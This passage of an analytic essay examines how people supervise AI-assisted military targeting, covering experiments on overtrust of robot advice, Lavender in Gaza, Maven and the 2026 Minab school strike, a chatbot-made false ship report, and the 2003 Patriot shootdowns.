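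People who kept their first answer after the AI contradicted them also became less confident, by 9.5 points out of 100 in the laboratory and 8.4 online. Agreement from the AI raised confidence by about 16 points in both experiments, even though it carried no information. That increase may be as worrying as people reversing their answers. A commander who is unsure about a target and then sees a matching recommendation may think that two independent judgements support the strike, and stop looking for more evidence.

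Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and in hindsight it was, since participants assumed that the robot was competent without any evidence of it. But it was less foolish from the participants' side. Those who gave way had started with confidence of only about 50 out of 100, compared with 66 or 67 for those who held firm. Online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. If that had been true, following it would have made sense, and they had little chance to find out otherwise. A participant who was right 72% of the time could expect even a robot that was right 90% of the time to contradict them in about four rounds out of 12, if their mistakes were unrelated. The random robot did so in about six, a difference few people would notice.

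How human the robot looked or sounded made little difference. When the robot talked with people in a lifelike way online, they changed 68% to 69% of the identifications it contradicted, compared with 65% when its verdict appeared as text. Holbrook and colleagues point out that even small differences could matter when lives are at stake, but removing a robot's face and voice would not solve the problem.

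Participants were also more willing to change "enemy" to "ally" than the reverse. If they had initially identified about as many enemies as allies, the contradictions led them to fire fewer missiles. Bad advice can make decisions much less accurate without making people more willing to kill.

### Why the rates differ

The percentages from the two sets of experiments are not directly comparable. Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases where the robot's advice contradicted the participant. The 18.2% for the public in the aircraft task covers every round with wrong advice, including rounds where the participant had already made the same mistake. If first answers were about as accurate as in the practice rounds, roughly 35% of the public and 11% of the cadets gave up a correct answer when an AI's advice contradicted it. Both figures are still well below Holbrook's 58% to 67%.

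Military training can explain only some of the gap, since young civilians also resisted wrong advice better in the aircraft task than in the drone task. The most likely reason is that participants in the easier aircraft rounds could compare the wing and tail with the guide again if they were unsure. In the drone task, the image gave no clue to the right answer once the symbol had disappeared, so participants could rely only on a fading memory or on the robot. The aircraft results therefore apply best to a supervisor with a clear picture and a known standard, and the drone results to one who cannot verify the recommendation. A supervisor looking at a blurred figure beside a building may be closer to the drone case.

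Time limits could make supervisors less likely to catch errors even when checking is possible. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Monica Tatasciore and Shayne Loft in which people used an automated adviser to help them assign uncrewed vehicles to missions. Participants caught fewer of the adviser's errors when they had 12 seconds to decide instead of 25.

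The timing of the advice may matter too. The aircraft and drone experiments both made people commit to an answer before they saw any advice. Many targeting systems instead show a candidate target to a person who hasn't yet formed an opinion. Committing first gives people a judgement of their own to defend, so these experiments may understate how far supervisors would follow a system that shows its recommendation first. To reduce overtrust, Holbrook and colleagues suggest giving people time to deliberate before they see the advice, but their participants had already answered once and still deferred to it most of the time.

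The wording of the advice can affect trust. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, an experiment on teams of people and software agents, participants distrusted an agent most when its messages described what it "thinks" a target is. They were less suspicious when the messages reported that it had already "marked" the target as friendly or enemy. The paper suggests that the tentative wording may prompt people to ask why. If so, confident wording could lead people to question advice less, even when it is no more accurate.

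In the aircraft and drone experiments, the advice was wrong half the time and participants saw at most a dozen recommendations. The results show how people treat an unfamiliar adviser of unknown quality. The experiments did not test the situation in which a very accurate aid should be most dangerous, such as when a supervisor has worked for six months with a system that almost never fails. Older research on automation suggests that this supervisor would catch fewer errors.

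### What officers believe and what they do

When asked whether they trust AI, officers are more cautious than the drone experiments suggest. Paul Lushenko, the army officer who wrote about the Kabul strike with Sarah Kreps, has studied attitudes to AI in the US military, in one case with the philosopher Robert Sparrow. According to Kahn and colleagues, this work shows that some military groups trust AI in theory but are conservative about how to use and oversee it. The cadets in their own study had similar views. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing.

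*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in military ethical decisions, found much the same when participants explained their choices in writing. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of those with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as saving more lives.

These answers are weak evidence that people decided independently. Hardly anyone would write that they had obeyed a robot without thinking, and people can sincerely give their own reasons for a conclusion that a machine suggested. A general attitude to AI may also not predict a decision made in seconds about a particular image. The West Point study measured both attitudes and decisions, and the cadets were more sceptical than the public and made fewer errors. But in the statistical model covering both groups, people with more favourable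 attitudes to AI were not significantly more likely to follow wrong advice.

### Less responsibility, but no clear rise in attacks

Some military ethicists worry that AI advice will weaken restraint by making soldiers feel less responsible. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a dispute between these pessimists and optimists who expect better information to reduce civilian casualties. Experiments at Belgium's Royal Military Academy are directly relevant to this dispute because they compare decisions made with and without an AI's help.

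In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino and colleagues had 31 cadets play drone operators, using a radar-like grid that showed friendly troops and sometimes an enemy. Sparing an enemy would lead to five friendly deaths. In the difficult cases, attacking put 10, 20 or 30 friendly troops at risk, each with a 10% to 50% chance of dying. The cadets worked with basic visual help, with an added scale showing the expected losses, or with a recommendation to attack or hold fire. The software recommended whichever option would lead to fewer deaths on average. With 20 troops at a 20% risk, an attack would kill four on average, so the software recommended attacking. At a 30% risk, it would kill six on average, so the software recommended holding fire.

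Cadets felt less responsible as the software did more. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating fell from 84 with basic help to 72 with the risk scale and 59 with a recommendation. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. The share of attacks didn't change significantly either (p = 0.07), but a sample this small could have missed a modest effect.

The design also limited how much the software could raise the number of attacks. Of the 15 combinations of troops and risk in the difficult cases, seven favoured attacking, seven favoured holding fire and one was a tie. A cadet who obeyed every recommendation would have attacked in about half of these cases, and the cadets already attacked in 54% on average across the three kinds of help. The experiment therefore shows that balanced advice did not noticeably increase attacks, but it does not rule out that AI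 advice could increase them.

*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) reports an experiment in which cadets received advice from either an aggressive or a conservative AI. The advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult trials, and they felt less responsible with either AI than without one. If advice can influence decisions in this way, the number of strikes that supervisors approve with a targeting system will depend partly on how aggressive its designers make it.

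In the group's experiment on time limits, 36 cadets and officers had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with and without AI advice. This time the risks included harm to civilians. Average felt responsibility was 75 without AI and 69 with it, and it was also slightly lower under the 4-second limit. Salatino and colleagues report only one influence on the rate of attack, the type of scenario. Participants attacked in 96% of cases where an attack was plainly justified, 60% of morally difficult cases and 2% of cases where they should have held fire.

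Guilt is part of a supervisor's personal risk, and a supervisor who feels less responsible can expect less of it if a strike goes wrong. The Belgian results suggest that AI advice reduces this risk even if the law and the chain of command stay the same. They do not show that people therefore attack more or check less. The responsibility ratings may partly reflect an accurate view that the software's designers share responsibility, and a person can hold that view and still take care.

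### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varied what participants stood to lose by approving a wrongful strike. Everyone was safe, anonymous or nearly so, and faced no penalty for a mistake, much like a remote supervisor whom nobody will ever question. Without a comparison group that had more at stake, the results can't show whether low personal risk caused any of the errors. Experiments on accountability in other settings have included such comparisons. A study of advice about targets could deduct pay from some participants for each civilian killed, or require some to defend their decisions before a panel of officers, and compare how often each group followed wrong advice.

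To measure overuse of force, researchers would also need a standard for which strikes a person who counted all the harm would approve. The aircraft task has right answers but doesn't include a decision to fire, and the difficult Belgian cases, which do, often have no agreed answer. For *Split-Second Decisions*, a study of time pressure and AI assistance, five military officers evaluated 128 scenarios in advance to find the morally challenging ones. A panel that included people who speak for civilians as well as soldiers could evaluate scenarios in the same way to set a standard. Researchers could then test whether AI advice leads participants to approve strikes that the panel would refuse.

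Even that experiment would miss one way AI could increase the number of strikes. In all of these studies, the researchers decided how many possible targets each participant would see, whereas real software can add to the list. A commander who approves 12 of 20 targets found by analysts might approve only 60 of 200 found by an AI. The approval rate would halve, from 60% to 30%, but the number of strikes would rise fivefold.

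## Approving targets at high volume: Gaza and Iran

When analysts find targets by hand, a commander can approve only the targets the analysts have had time to prepare. Software that searches the same intelligence in minutes can propose targets much faster, but a person still has to approve each one. Approval then becomes the slowest step, and a government that wants more strikes has to make people approve targets faster. The main cases in which this may have happened are the wars in Gaza from 2023 and in Iran in 2026.

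Software that finds targets faster can make approval more careful or more hasty, depending on what superiors do with the time it saves. Suppose a targeting staff spends 80% of its time finding targets and 20% checking them, and AI then takes over all the finding. If the commander asks for as many targets as before, the staff can spend five times as long checking each one. If the commander asks for ten times as many, the staff can spend only half as long on each as it did before.

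High volume also makes checking less worthwhile for the supervisor personally. An hour spent on one target delays all the others in the queue. And if investigators can examine only a fixed number of strikes, each mistake is less likely to be discovered. In the earlier illustration of the checking condition, where the AI was wrong 10% of the time, a check gave the supervisor a benefit of 2 units and a burden of 1. With ten times as many strikes and no more investigators, the benefit would fall to 0.2. This applies best to strikes that kill a few people unknown outside the area, since a mistake that kills 100 children will probably attract attention however many other strikes there are.

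### What 86 seconds means

An essay in War on the Rocks takes the widely cited pace of the war in Iran, 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, and calculates that it leaves about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. That figure is the average interval between strikes, not a measured review time. Several people can review different targets at once, and they can start days before the first strike.

The table shows how much difference this makes if each target needs one reviewer and reviewers work in shifts around the clock.

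| Reviewers working at any one time | Time per target if they review 1,000 in 24 hours | Time per target if they review 1,000 in five days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 7 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 6 hours |

In practice, several people may have to examine each target. If these include an intelligence analyst, an imagery specialist, a weapons planner, a lawyer and a commander, a staff of 50 split evenly among those roles has only 10 people at each stage. Adding analysts doesn't give a commander more time. A commander who must personally approve every target stays in the top row of the table, unless they delegate the decision or approve the whole list without examining each entry.

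Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told Newsweek that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target and that mistakes will follow (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). This expert judgement may well be right, but Feldstein gave no figure for how long reviews took.

### More mistakes from a more accurate system

A military that carries out more strikes can hit more wrong targets even if its error rate falls. If it carries out 100 strikes and 4% hit the wrong target, it makes four mistakes. If AI halves the error rate to 2% but the military carries out 1,000 strikes, it makes 20. Its government could truthfully announce that the error rate had halved even though the number of wrongful strikes had risen fivefold.

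That increase does not necessarily mean that force is overused, because the second campaign also hits 980 valid targets instead of 96. If a wrongful strike does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, as assumed earlier, and every valid target is equally worth hitting, someone who counted all the harm would still prefer the larger campaign.

The later targets on a long list are probably worth less than the first ones. Of the 900 additional strikes, 882 hit valid targets and 18 hit wrong ones, and those 18 do 162 units of harm. The additional strikes are justified only if each valid target is worth at least 0.18 units, compared with 1 for the original targets. An air-defence radar might be worth that much when a foot soldier asleep at home would not. Strikes on valid targets can also kill bystanders, which raises that minimum further. AI can therefore lead to overuse without becoming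 less accurate, if it makes marginal targets so easy to find that nobody asks whether they are worth attacking.

### Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military has used at least two systems to find targets in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures. Lavender rates individuals by how likely they are to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in a 2023 interview that analysts had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while a new machine produced 100 a day during the war of May 2021. Since the military attacked about half of the machine's targets, by his account, producing targets was evidently no longer the slow step.

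The best-known account of Lavender comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine in April 2024. They said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. About two weeks in, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that roughly 90% were correct. Commanders then let officers rely on the list without examining why the software had chosen a particular person. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites the magazine's report that personnel often served as a "rubber stamp".

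If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. But the rate depends on who counts as a militant. An officer told Abraham that the number of names kept changing as commanders moved the cut-off, and the software reportedly flagged some police officers and civil defence workers because they communicated in similar ways to militants. A lower cut-off produces more targets and more mistakes. By changing this software setting, commanders were choosing a strike threshold, in the sense used earlier.

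The same officer's account casts doubt on the common explanation that approvals took 20 seconds because there were so many targets. He said he handled dozens a day. If that means 50, he spent about 17 minutes a day on them, and ten minutes on each would have fitted into a working day of a little over eight hours. He may have had other urgent duties, but a more likely explanation for the short reviews is that his superiors required almost nothing of him. Another officer described constant pressure from above to "bring us more targets".

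The Israeli military denied the central claims. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The denial only partly contradicts the officers' accounts, because a directive may require an examination that people in a hurry reduce to a glance. The officers are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their figures of 20 seconds and 10% against military records.

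### Rules that commanders loosened

Later reporting attributes more of the killing of civilians to commanders' decisions than to the software. In December 2024, the New York Times reported that Israel's military leadership had issued an order on 7 October 2023, within hours of the Hamas attack, that allowed mid-ranking officers to endanger up to 20 civilians in a single strike. The order covered strikes on ordinary fighters as well as senior ones. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had often approved strikes only if they expected no civilian to be hurt, and the limit was rarely 10 or more. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed and insisted that its conduct was lawful.

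The officers in +972 Magazine had described much the same limits, of 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant. With limits that high, the software's accuracy matters less than it might seem. In 100 strikes on names from Lavender, a 10% error rate would mean 10 wrong targets. A limit of 20 would allow up to 2,000 bystander deaths in the same strikes, even if every name were correct. Many strikes would have killed far fewer.

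By the magazine's own account, commanders also approved wide use of Lavender only about two weeks after the order, so an overwhelming number of machine-generated names was not why they lowered their standards.

AI still made a difference. Permission to strike ordinary fighters in their homes is of little use without the names and locations of thousands of them, which analysts working by hand would have struggled to supply. The rules determined how much harm each strike could do, and the software helped determine how many strikes there could be. For example, if a new rule raises the permitted harm per strike from 5 civilians to 20, and a new list raises the number of strikes tenfold, total permitted harm rises by a factor of 40, whereas the rule alone would raise it by a factor of four.

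It is fairly well established that Israel used AI to help produce targets in Gaza, that it produced them much faster than before, and that commanders accepted more civilian deaths per strike. How carefully the typical approver checked targets is unclear, because the evidence is a few officers' descriptions of their own work. Most plausibly, AI increased the number of strikes under a policy commanders had already chosen. That policy, more than the software, explains why individual approvers took so little care.

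### Maven and the first day in Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a bombing campaign against Iran. American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, a platform by the US company Palantir that grew out of the older Maven targeting program. According to Military Times, the system combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted communications, classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans. Claude, a language model made by the US company Anthropic, ran inside the system and helped rank targets by importance.

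The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 in its first month, according to O'Connor. That is an average of a little over 400 a day after the first day. The people approving targets were probably under the most pressure before the war began, when they had to prepare the opening list.

The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the fullest account of that preparation, drawing on officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation. In past conflicts, staff took hours to list proposed targets and assess how they served the operation's aims. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's reporting on the investigation, adds that diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the attack, leaving only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential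 targets.

The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, so the number of strikes was first of all a political decision. The United States also opened its 2003 war in Iraq with hundreds of cruise missiles in a day, long before Maven existed. But without Maven, the staff might have told the White House that it could not prepare so many targets in time. A president who knows that 1,000 targets can be ready within days is more likely to ask for that many. Maven may have increased the number of strikes by making the order feasible, though nobody has shown how many the administration would have accepted without it.

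The Washington Post reported, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*, that the military added hundreds of new locations to its target lists in the weeks before the attack. But the software could find only a limited number of worthwhile targets. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Feldstein argues that American leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with success. If so, they may have overvalued the later targets on the list, which is what causes overuse in the example of the 900 additional strikes.

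### How a school stayed on the target list

One target on the first day was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit it on a Saturday morning, a school day in Iran. The site was on the target list because American records still classified it as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force.

The records had been wrong for years. The school was once part of a naval compound, but commercial satellite images analysed for the Los Angeles Times suggest that workers had finished the walls and entrances separating it from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website and was active on social media.

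In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them, but the note had no effect. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the analyst entered it in a digital tool that was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets. That database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people typing in updates, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting its entry in the database.

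The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, its age does not fully explain the error, because a picture from 2019 should already have shown the walls and perhaps the playground. Someone may have looked at a picture of a school and seen a military building because the record described it as one. The drone crew in Uruzgan had made a similar mistake with much better images.

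In late February 2026, the old classification was entered into Maven with the rest of the intelligence. Naval units of the Revolutionary Guard were a high priority, and the school's site became a recommended target for the first day. The recommendation then went through reviews that normally involve analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the classification remained high at every stage.

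Several reviews protect against errors much less than they appear to when they all depend on the same record. Suppose five reviewers each catch half the errors they see. If they use separate evidence, only about 3% of errors get past all five. If they all consult the same database, a mistake in it can get past everyone, and each approval makes the next reviewer more confident. The reviewers at Minab may have been careful in other respects but failed to check the shared record against separate evidence.

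The military had other chances to catch the mistake. American doctrine includes an optional procedure, target vetting, for checking whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone vetted this site. The Pentagon's civilian-protection staff, which had recently undergone deep cuts, did not review the school.

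Some staff at Central Command also expected Maven to warn them about stale or inconsistent intelligence, according to the officials who described the investigation. They did not know where that expectation came from. If the account is right, this was an error of omission, a kind of automation bias that the experiments on advice about targets did not test.

### Whether people or software failed

Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says.

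The staff thought the software was checking the age of the intelligence, and Palantir thought that was the military's job, so possibly nobody was checking it. Even if Palantir is right about the contract, the outcome would be no better. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, which suggests that the earlier version did not do this, at least not reliably.

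Former military officials had given a different emphasis in March, blaming the people who build target lists over many years (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). The compound would have been a planned target, chosen long in advance and subject to scrutiny by military lawyers. Human reviewers would normally have looked at it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If anything had seemed odd, they could have asked for image-analysis software to compare new satellite pictures with old ones. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school.

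That account and the later one conflict less than their headlines do. People created the false record and failed to correct it, and then some of them relied on software to catch what they had missed. The later account is more reliable on what happened in February because its sources worked on the investigation, whereas Albergotti's sources reasoned partly from how the process usually works. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources. Officials who blame software may be protecting colleagues, and former officials who helped build military AI may want to defend it.

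The American military had problems with outdated target data before it had Maven. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of its data was 10 or 20 years old. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counter-terrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do it. He saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

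The Minab school was a fixed site with known coordinates and a label that people had given it years before, so better image recognition in Maven would have helped only if someone had used it to question the label. This makes two accuracy figures that often come up in discussions of Minab less relevant than they seem. Military Times cites Pentagon data, first published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects in images correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts.

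Claude powers part of the Maven system. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that the attack did not necessarily use that part. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* likewise found that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target.

AI therefore was not the source of this target, and Minab might have been on the list even if people had drawn it up entirely by hand. More likely, AI helped put the school among the first day's targets and gave some reviewers the false impression that the intelligence had been checked. The rush came from the political order, though Maven made it possible to carry it out so quickly. A slower campaign with the same database might have hit the school a week later, or it might have given someone time to look at a recent photograph.

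Larry Lewis, who analysed civilian casualties from drones in Afghanistan, told Newsweek that such deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which only copies existing military tasks can speed up that type of error. Drone crews in Afghanistan made the error without recommendations from AI, but the software increases the number of such assumptions that can reach a commander in a day.

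### The UN's findings and the unpublished inquiry

A United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September 2026 that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (YAC News, 2026) quotes the mission's conclusion that the school building "was the intended point of impact". The first missile struck the lower floor. The second hit the upper floor, where children had moved, and killed many of them.

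The mission classed the strike as an indiscriminate attack. It did not find that the United States had set out to kill children. But according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, it concluded that American forces knew of a substantial risk of striking a civilian building and acted recklessly. This is hard to reconcile with the reviewers all being highly confident that the site was military. Some people may have known of the risk while others were confident, or the mission may hold that anyone who attacks on such old intelligence must know that it could be wrong.

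The mission also reported that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials who described the Pentagon's investigation instead cited an old classification that nobody had corrected. Both accounts could be true if planners thought the commander was visiting what they took to be a naval building. But the difference matters for judging the supervisors, because a report about one man's whereabouts can be urgent, while supervisors have plenty of time to check a building that has stood in the same place for years. The mission worked from interviews, videos, satellite images, weapons analysis and Iranian statements, which are good evidence of what hit the school but weaker evidence of what American planners believed.

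The death toll is also uncertain, though the estimates all fall between about 150 and 180. According to Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công*, the UN mission's figure of 156 dead, including 120 pupils, comes from numbers that Minab's prosecutor published in April. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Reports from the first weeks were generally higher, with at least 168 dead in Military Times and 175 in a Newswav headline. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reported that Iranian officials claimed between 168 and 180, and quoted a journalist who objected that nobody independent had confirmed any of these numbers.

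The Pentagon has not published its findings, which would settle some of these disagreements. Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, and officials said in September that the investigation had been nearly complete for months. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, CNN had reported in July that the military delayed a related intelligence review. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, which took place on 3 November. O'Connor found that the report was still unreleased on 26 November.

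If the Pentagon did delay it because of the elections, the administration evidently thought it could lose votes over the deaths of foreign children. Kreps and Lushenko doubted that American voters impose that kind of electoral risk. The delay would also show how a political leader can reduce the risk without changing how targets are approved.

### The Chinese ship

In another incident during the war with Iran, AI seems to have produced the error itself. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false intelligence report, circulated across the US military in the spring, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

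According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the result into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and sent it out.

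Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. They discovered how the analyst had produced it and called the operation off. One source told CNN that it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

This was an attempt to board a ship, not a strike, and it involved one report instead of a list of 1,000 targets. But it came about partly because AI had made it easy to write up a finding in the official format. That used to take some effort, and a reader could reasonably assume that whoever had made the effort had also looked at the evidence. Once software does the formatting, a weak guess can look the same as a careful assessment. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write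 Report* notes that the Pentagon had promoted a platform for its staff that could, among other things, format documents at "unprecedented speed".

Keating considers the incident a textbook case of automation bias. That is probably right, but it isn't known how the analyst reached the conclusion or whether they tried to verify it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who studies wargames at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. Schneider thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see where the information came from.

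Here AI supplied a false reason for an operation that nobody would otherwise have planned, rather than increasing the number of operations by speeding up a policy that leaders had already chosen. The analyst seems not to have been careful enough at the start, and the officials who read the report were not careful enough for a while but later were.

Their recovery is evidence that human oversight can work. No account explains what made officials look again, so any explanation of why oversight worked for the ship and not for the school is speculative. They had a single operation to consider, not one of 1,000. They also had much more to lose, because Americans would have been on the ship's deck and China could retaliate. The families in Minab could not harm the officials or their forces. The moral hazard argument predicts this contrast, but two incidents are far too few to test it, and one of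 them became public only because people leaked it.

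## Supervising weapons that select and attack targets themselves

The officials who called off the boarding of the Chinese ship had time to recheck a report. Someone supervising an autonomous weapon on the loop may have only seconds, and the attack goes ahead if they do nothing.

### When doing nothing means attacking

Suppose a weapon finds 1,000 possible targets, 50 of them wrong, and its supervisor judges perfectly but has time to review only 60% of the valid targets and 60% of the wrong ones. If every attack needs approval, the weapon hits no wrong targets but fails to attack 380 of the 950 valid ones. If attacks go ahead unless the supervisor stops them, it hits all the valid targets and 20 wrong ones. Letting 380 incoming missiles through would be a disaster, which is why air-defence systems have automatic modes. The case for attacking by default is much weaker when the targets are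 trucks on a road, because missing one may do little harm.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a US Army Research Laboratory psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with the Patriot and similar systems, argues that people are very poor at supervising weapons that select and attack targets themselves. Operators have to stay alert through long periods in which nothing unusual happens, and they gradually lose the overall picture they need to intervene well. An American general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

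Supervisors may also have a personal reason not to intervene. If they deliberately stop an attack and the target was real, everyone knows who let it go, whereas a wrongful attack that nobody stopped can be attributed to a fault in the machine.

Supervision gets harder when one person oversees many weapons. Suppose each weapon begins an attack about once every 10 minutes, at random, and the supervisor needs 8 seconds to judge it. With one weapon, there is about a 1% chance that another attack begins before the supervisor has finished. With 10 weapons the chance is 12%, and with 50 it is 49%. Adding supervisors would help, but part of the appeal of autonomy is that it requires fewer people.

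### What the person who activates the weapon can know

Much of the judgement therefore has to come before the weapon finds anything. Whoever activates it may be able to set the area it searches, how long it searches and what types of target it attacks. They are approving every attack that fits those settings, so they need to predict what will enter the area.

Suppose there is a 2% chance each hour that a civilian vehicle the weapon would mistake for a military one drives into the search area. Over a 24-hour search, the risk of finding at least one such vehicle rises to 38%. A commander who has just watched live video may know the area well at launch but have little idea who will be there by evening. Keeping the search small and short keeps the commander's prediction of who will be there close to what they have seen.

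Distance also adds uncertainty. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an operator guiding a drone to an area, where it searches for and identifies the target on its own. The expert warns that if the drone has to fly 200 kilometres by itself, an error along the way could make it a threat to civilians or friendly forces.

The commander also depends on choices that engineers made years earlier about what counts as a target. Those choices contributed to one of the best-documented failures in air defence.

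### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot operates lower, among friendly aircraft. According to Hawley, Army guidance initially told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles that came too fast for a person to manage each step. Hawley warned in an unpublished paper in 1992 that relying on automatic mode would cause trouble.

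In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The criteria for that classification were so broad that a jet descending towards its airfield met them, because they covered many such missiles from around the world, not just the ones Iraq might have.

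The Patriot crew's display showed the Tornado as a missile coming straight at them. The aircraft's identification transponder didn't answer their equipment's query because of a fault the airmen didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but they had been trained to fire early and trust the system.

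Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, puts the time from detection to impact at less than ten seconds. The British figure is more credible because the inquiry had the flight recorder and witness statements. The difference matters because the group proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision. The Patriot crew had about a minute and still fired on the Tornado; more time helps only if the supervisor has other information to check the machine against.

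The British account describes the crew launching the missile, so a person may have approved this attack. The second shootdown was more clearly a failure of on-the-loop supervision. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone made them ready. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. According to Hawley, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired once it was ready. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, but its seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor hit the aircraft and killed the pilot.

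The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Commanders had added a human step to prevent another accident, but the officer didn't realise that this step was the decision to attack.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war, nine against real missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were errors. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition flights, so the system shot down only about one friendly flight in 20,000. The two rates differ so much because real missiles were rare, and even a very small chance of misclassifying each aircraft made a large share of the engagements wrong. A supervisor who knows that the software almost never mistakes a plane for a missile can therefore trust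 an alarm far too much. These figures leave out any false alarms that crews caught in time, which would be the successes of human supervision.

The Patriot crews were poorly prepared to catch the software's errors. Earlier tests had shown that the software misclassified aircraft, but Hawley found that this information never reached operator training. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had let some of the officers' skills in following other air traffic "atrophy". The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control.

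After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This put a person back in the loop. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time for such approval, but no more came after the order.

### The airliner over the Gulf

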